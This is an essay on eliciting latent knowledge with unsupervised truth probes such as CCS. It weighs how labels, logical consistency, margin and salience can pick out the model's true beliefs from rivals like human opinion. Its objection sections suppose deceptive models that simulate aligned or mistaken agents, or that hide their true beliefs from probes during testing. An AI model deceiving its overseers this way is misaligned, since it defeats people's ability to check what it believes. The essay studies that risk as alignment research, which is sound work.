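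To get a count of five, we have to start from the list of features instead of the coordinates. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does this by extracting features with a sparse autoencoder and then using entropy to measure how the information is spread over them. The result can exceed the number of neurons, but it depends on the autoencoder having found the right features.

Effective dimension also does not give the O(d² log d) limit in the same comment. If each of an activation's d numbers has b bits, the layer has at most 2^(bd) distinguishable states. The logarithm of that count is bd, which grows only in proportion to d. If the depth grows as log d, including every layer raises the growth only to d log d.

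The limit is larger if the states are possible settings of the parameters. A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(bP) settings. The base-2 logarithm of that number is bP, which grows as d² log d under the commenter's assumptions. GPT-3 6.7B, for example, has 6.4 billion parameters but only 131,072 activation numbers per token. The original reply was about how many different networks training could produce, while the edit was about how many different states one network can be in.

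### Features with more than one dimension

Effective dimension can also be larger than the number of features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to the inputs on which it is active. The paper calls a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude would form two features if they varied independently.

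Some features do not split into independent one-dimensional parts. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A position on a circle takes two numbers to specify, and knowing one narrows down the other. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Saturday. The circle is one feature with two effective dimensions, and the plane that contains it has infinitely many directions. Engels and colleagues also expect a layer to hold many more than d features, most of them inactive at any moment, so the number of features may be higher or lower than the effective dimension.

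Truth may be a feature of this kind. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes it as a cone, which consists of a set of orthogonal directions and all their weighted sums with no negative weights. All the directions in the cone represent the same concept. If Roger's 20 orthogonal probes spanned such a cone, their roughly one million on-off combinations would all be one feature.

Adding probes together gives a rough test of this. In the cluster dataset, the sum of two correct probes is also correct. In the sign-pattern construction, the sum of two orthogonal patterns scores zero on the half of the facts where they disagree. Whatever its scale and constant, its loss is at least 0.2 on those facts, and so at least 0.1 on average. Roger reports in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that sums of the 20 probes often had low loss once rescaled. This suggests that the probes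 mostly agreed, though it can't rule out disagreement on a small share of questions.

### From counts to bits

The logarithm is a doubtful definition of a feature, but it does measure the information needed to pick out one candidate, which is log₂ N bits when there are N equally likely candidates. Saying "there are 2^d truth-like labellings" is therefore equivalent to saying "it takes d bits to find the right one", and both commenters could accept these statements. The first commenter suggested that thousands of bits might still make Burns's plan work, since they would be enough to choose among 2^thousands of candidates.

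| Source of the estimate | Candidates | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's usual guess | 2 to 8 | 1 to 3 |
| Burns's higher figure | 1,024 | 10 |
| Roger's on-off combinations of 20 probes | about 1 million | 20 |
| 300 groups of facts | 2^300 | 300 |
| Sign patterns at a width of 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 4,096 |

Choosing one of Roger's 20 probes, instead of one of their combinations, would take only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

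The estimates are much closer together when measured in bits. Even the sign patterns need only about 400 times as many bits as Burns's higher figure.

### How far labels can go

A person who knows some of the answers can supply bits by labeling questions. If we can always find a question for which half of the remaining candidates give "Yes" and half give "No", each correct label removes half of them, and log₂ N labels reduce N candidates to one. That takes 20 labels for a million candidates and 300 for 2^300. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because k yes-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k cases.

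Randomly chosen questions are less efficient, but the number of labels needed still grows only with the logarithm of N. A candidate that is wrong on at least 10 percent of questions matches all n random labels with probability at most 0.9^n. Removing every such candidate with 95 percent probability takes about 160 labels for a million candidates and about 2,000 for 2^300 candidates.

Even exponentially many candidates may therefore be manageable if people can label a few thousand questions. In the groups-of-facts example, one label per group settles every other question in the group. In the sign-pattern construction, each label removes exactly half of the remaining patterns, which is as efficient as possible, but finding the correct pattern takes d labels, one for each of the d facts. The researcher has then answered every question by hand, so the probe provides no new answers.

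Halving also fails if the candidates differ on too few questions. If each false candidate differs from the truth on only one question, and it is a different question for each, then one label eliminates at most one candidate, so finding the truth among a million candidates could take almost a million labels.

The greatest difficulty is that the labels come from people. Suppose the two remaining candidates are "true" and "what humans believe". The second matches every human label by definition. If all the labels are correct, "true" matches them too, and if any are wrong, they rule it out. One more bit would decide between the two candidates, but people can't supply it by labelling more questions. A researcher would be better off with 2^300 candidates that differ on questions people can check than with two that differ only on questions they can't.

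One commenter suggested taking labels from scientific questions that are open today but will probably be answered soon. The answers could separate the truth from what people believed beforehand. They would not necessarily rule out a more specific alternative that Farquhar and colleagues describe in *Discussion Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge*, a forum post about their paper. To reason about the possibility of being mistaken, an advanced model might simulate an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about the point a researcher wants to check. The facts available for testing might never distinguish that agent's beliefs from the model's own.

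Labels can still help with questions that people have not labelled. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports that probes on the middle layers of its models, trained with or without labels, generalised well from easy examples to hard ones. They also generalised well to contexts in which the models had been trained to give untruthful answers.

Canavan and colleagues found such generalisation less dependable. They trained a probe with labels on simple number comparisons, then tested it on telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. On Llama 3.1 70B it reached an AUROC of 0.87. When at least 99 percent of the training sequences were safe, none of their other methods exceeded 0.75. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, this probe scored only 0.67. In their tests, adding the CCS loss to training on easy labels helped only sometimes.

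The commenter who broadly shared Burns's optimism thought labels could only make a method more likely to work, but that researchers should suspect overfitting if they needed labels for good performance. On this view, a probe trained for consistency could be independently checked against labels, and a probe trained on labels could be independently checked for consistency. Burns agreed about the first check but doubted that the second would add much information.

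### What logical constraints can rule out

CCS uses only the rule for negation. Adding the rule for "and" removes more candidates. For example, three independent facts, A, B and C, and their conjunctions, "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C", can be labelled true or false in 2^6 = 64 ways. Under the rule, the labels of A, B and C determine the other three, so only 2^3 = 8 of the 64 labellings obey it.

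The rule supplies three of the six bits. Its share grows with the number of facts, reaching 98 percent for 100 facts and all their pairwise conjunctions. But n independent facts always leave 2^n labellings, as in the earlier example with 90 basic facts, and adding more rules or more complicated sentences cannot reduce this number.

As Burns and colleagues suggested, conjunctions provide one bit of information that negation cannot, which is whether a labelling has true and false the right way round. If we reverse every label in each of the 8 labellings, only "all true" and "all false" still obey the rule for "and". For the other six, a researcher could therefore tell which way to read the probe without any labels.

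Kaarel Hänni proposed taking this as far as possible by searching for a feature that satisfies every rule of inference, or whose values form a coherent set of probabilities. For example, "P", "P implies Q" and "not Q" cannot all be true, so the loss could penalise a probe that assigns high probabilities to all three. Hänni noted that ordinary language blurs the difference between "P and Q", "P implies Q" and "Q, supposing P". A restricted set of sentences, such as combinations of claims about the heights of famous buildings, might therefore be safer.

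Hänni proposed finding a model's preferences by searching for a feature that obeys the axioms of expected utility, but acknowledged a similar lack of uniqueness. The expected value of any quantity obeys those axioms, so the search could return the expected value of something unrelated to what the model prefers.

Truth probes already seem to follow some of these rules. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", although they did worse with "or" on several topics. This makes stricter checks feasible, but if the model itself has difficulty with "or", a check that uses the word might penalise a probe that does track truth.

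Consistency could help in another way if rivals are less consistent than truth. One commenter suggested choosing the candidate that best obeys the consistency rules, reasoning that a more intelligent system should contradict itself less than the humans it imitates. Keeping a fictional world consistent should also take more work than describing the real one. But even a very capable model may not be highly consistent. Computing coherent probabilities is so demanding, even approximately, that Farquhar and colleagues suspected a superintelligence powerful enough to gain a decisive advantage would be easier to build than one with mostly coherent beliefs. A strict consistency test might then reject the model's own beliefs and accept a simpler, more consistent set.

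### Margin and salience

One could also prefer probes that separate true from false statements by a wide margin. The margin is the smallest absolute score that a probe of length 1 gives to any statement. Every sign pattern has length √d, so scaling it to length 1 gives every fact a score of 1/√d or −1/√d. At a width of d = 4,096, all 2^4,096 patterns have the same margin of 1/64, so preferring a wide margin does not help choose among them.

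The result is very different if truth has its own direction. In the example with 400 groups, a probe can combine the common truth direction with the groups' separate directions. The table gives the widest margin any probe can reach for a labelling that is wrong on a given number of groups.

| Groups labelled wrongly | Widest possible margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.05 |

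Mislabelling a single group cuts the margin by more than half. Preferring a wide margin therefore narrows 2^400 labellings to two without using any labels, which provides 399 bits of information. The remaining two are the truth and its exact reverse, which have the same margin because reversing a probe changes the sign of every score but not its size.

However, the calculation does not depend on the common direction representing truth. If it represented popular opinion instead, a wide margin would favour popular opinion just as strongly. Canavan and colleagues found this kind of substitution in a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of their methods that used no labels for the task matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

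The margin also depends on the scale of each direction, which may not reflect its importance to the model. Burns started with variance-based methods and later moved away from them. He thought it odd to care so much about high-variance directions when later layers can rescale them.

Even an imperfect preference for the truth reduces the number of bits that must come from outside training. If training finds the truth in a fraction p of runs, about log₂(1/p) more bits are needed, regardless of how many other labellings have low loss. In the experiment with Alice the anti-capitalist, the probes split almost evenly between her answer and the correct one, so about one more bit was needed, which is within Burns's estimate. Researchers can group the results of many runs without labels, but they need outside information to know which group is right.

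### Burns's tests and the objections to them

Burns wanted to combine enough properties of truth to identify it uniquely, and did not think human supervision would help much. His main test uses questions that no human can answer. On these questions, human opinion should stay near 50 percent, and only the model's own belief should be confident.

This would supply the bit of information that human labels can't. It also works with the CCS loss, because a probe that gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on that pair. If a dataset contained many such questions, human opinion would no longer be truth-like.

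One commenter objected that people are often confident about things they get wrong, so a feature for human opinion might also give confident answers. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which they know people have no real opinion, and the commenter agreed that this might work. The commenter still worried that a deceptive model might not represent the truth when tested, and might produce only the activations that fit human beliefs.

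Experiments by Canavan and colleagues raise a more practical problem. They mixed proposed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. An ideal probe would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50 percent means that a method was equally confident about both. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60 percent, though some ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

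In a shorter account of the study, they add that one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe can evidently give confident answers to questions that have no correct answer, so its confidence on questions that no human can answer does not show that it has found the model's beliefs. The CCS loss may contribute to this, because it rewards confidence on every training pair. The test is limited, though, because a political value judgement differs from a factual question that is too hard for people. Some methods also did badly because they had merely learned to tell the two kinds of text apart.

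Farquhar and colleagues objected to the assumption that the main rival would be human opinion. A misaligned superintelligence, for example, could probably simulate an aligned one very well. The simulated agent might know as much as the model itself and be just as confident on questions that no human can answer, so Burns's test would not expose it. They could not think of any properties specific to a model's own knowledge, though they found it moderately plausible that some exist. They were more than 95 percent confident that CCS would not directly help alignment strategies, and about 70 percent confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency methods in general.

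Their own attempt to find simulated viewpoints gives Burns some support. They built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and expected CCS to recover those beliefs. Instead they got many inaccurate probes that disagreed with one another. Most of the researchers stayed at least 90 percent confident in their original hypothesis, but the result suggests that such viewpoints are not always prominent enough for CCS to find.

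The first commenter proposed avoiding the choice between predictors. To check whether an outcome is bad, a researcher could search for any consistent and prominent predictor that labels it differently from obviously good outcomes, and treat the outcome as suspect if one exists. This needs no extra bits, because the search includes the true predictor. However, it gives false alarms whenever some other predictor, such as human opinion, wrongly labels a good outcome as different.

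With a few candidates, that drawback might be acceptable. In the sign-pattern construction, half of the patterns that accept the obviously good outcomes reject any given new outcome, so the method would reject every new outcome. The commenter therefore still needed salience or simplicity to rule out most of the consistent predictors but not the true one.
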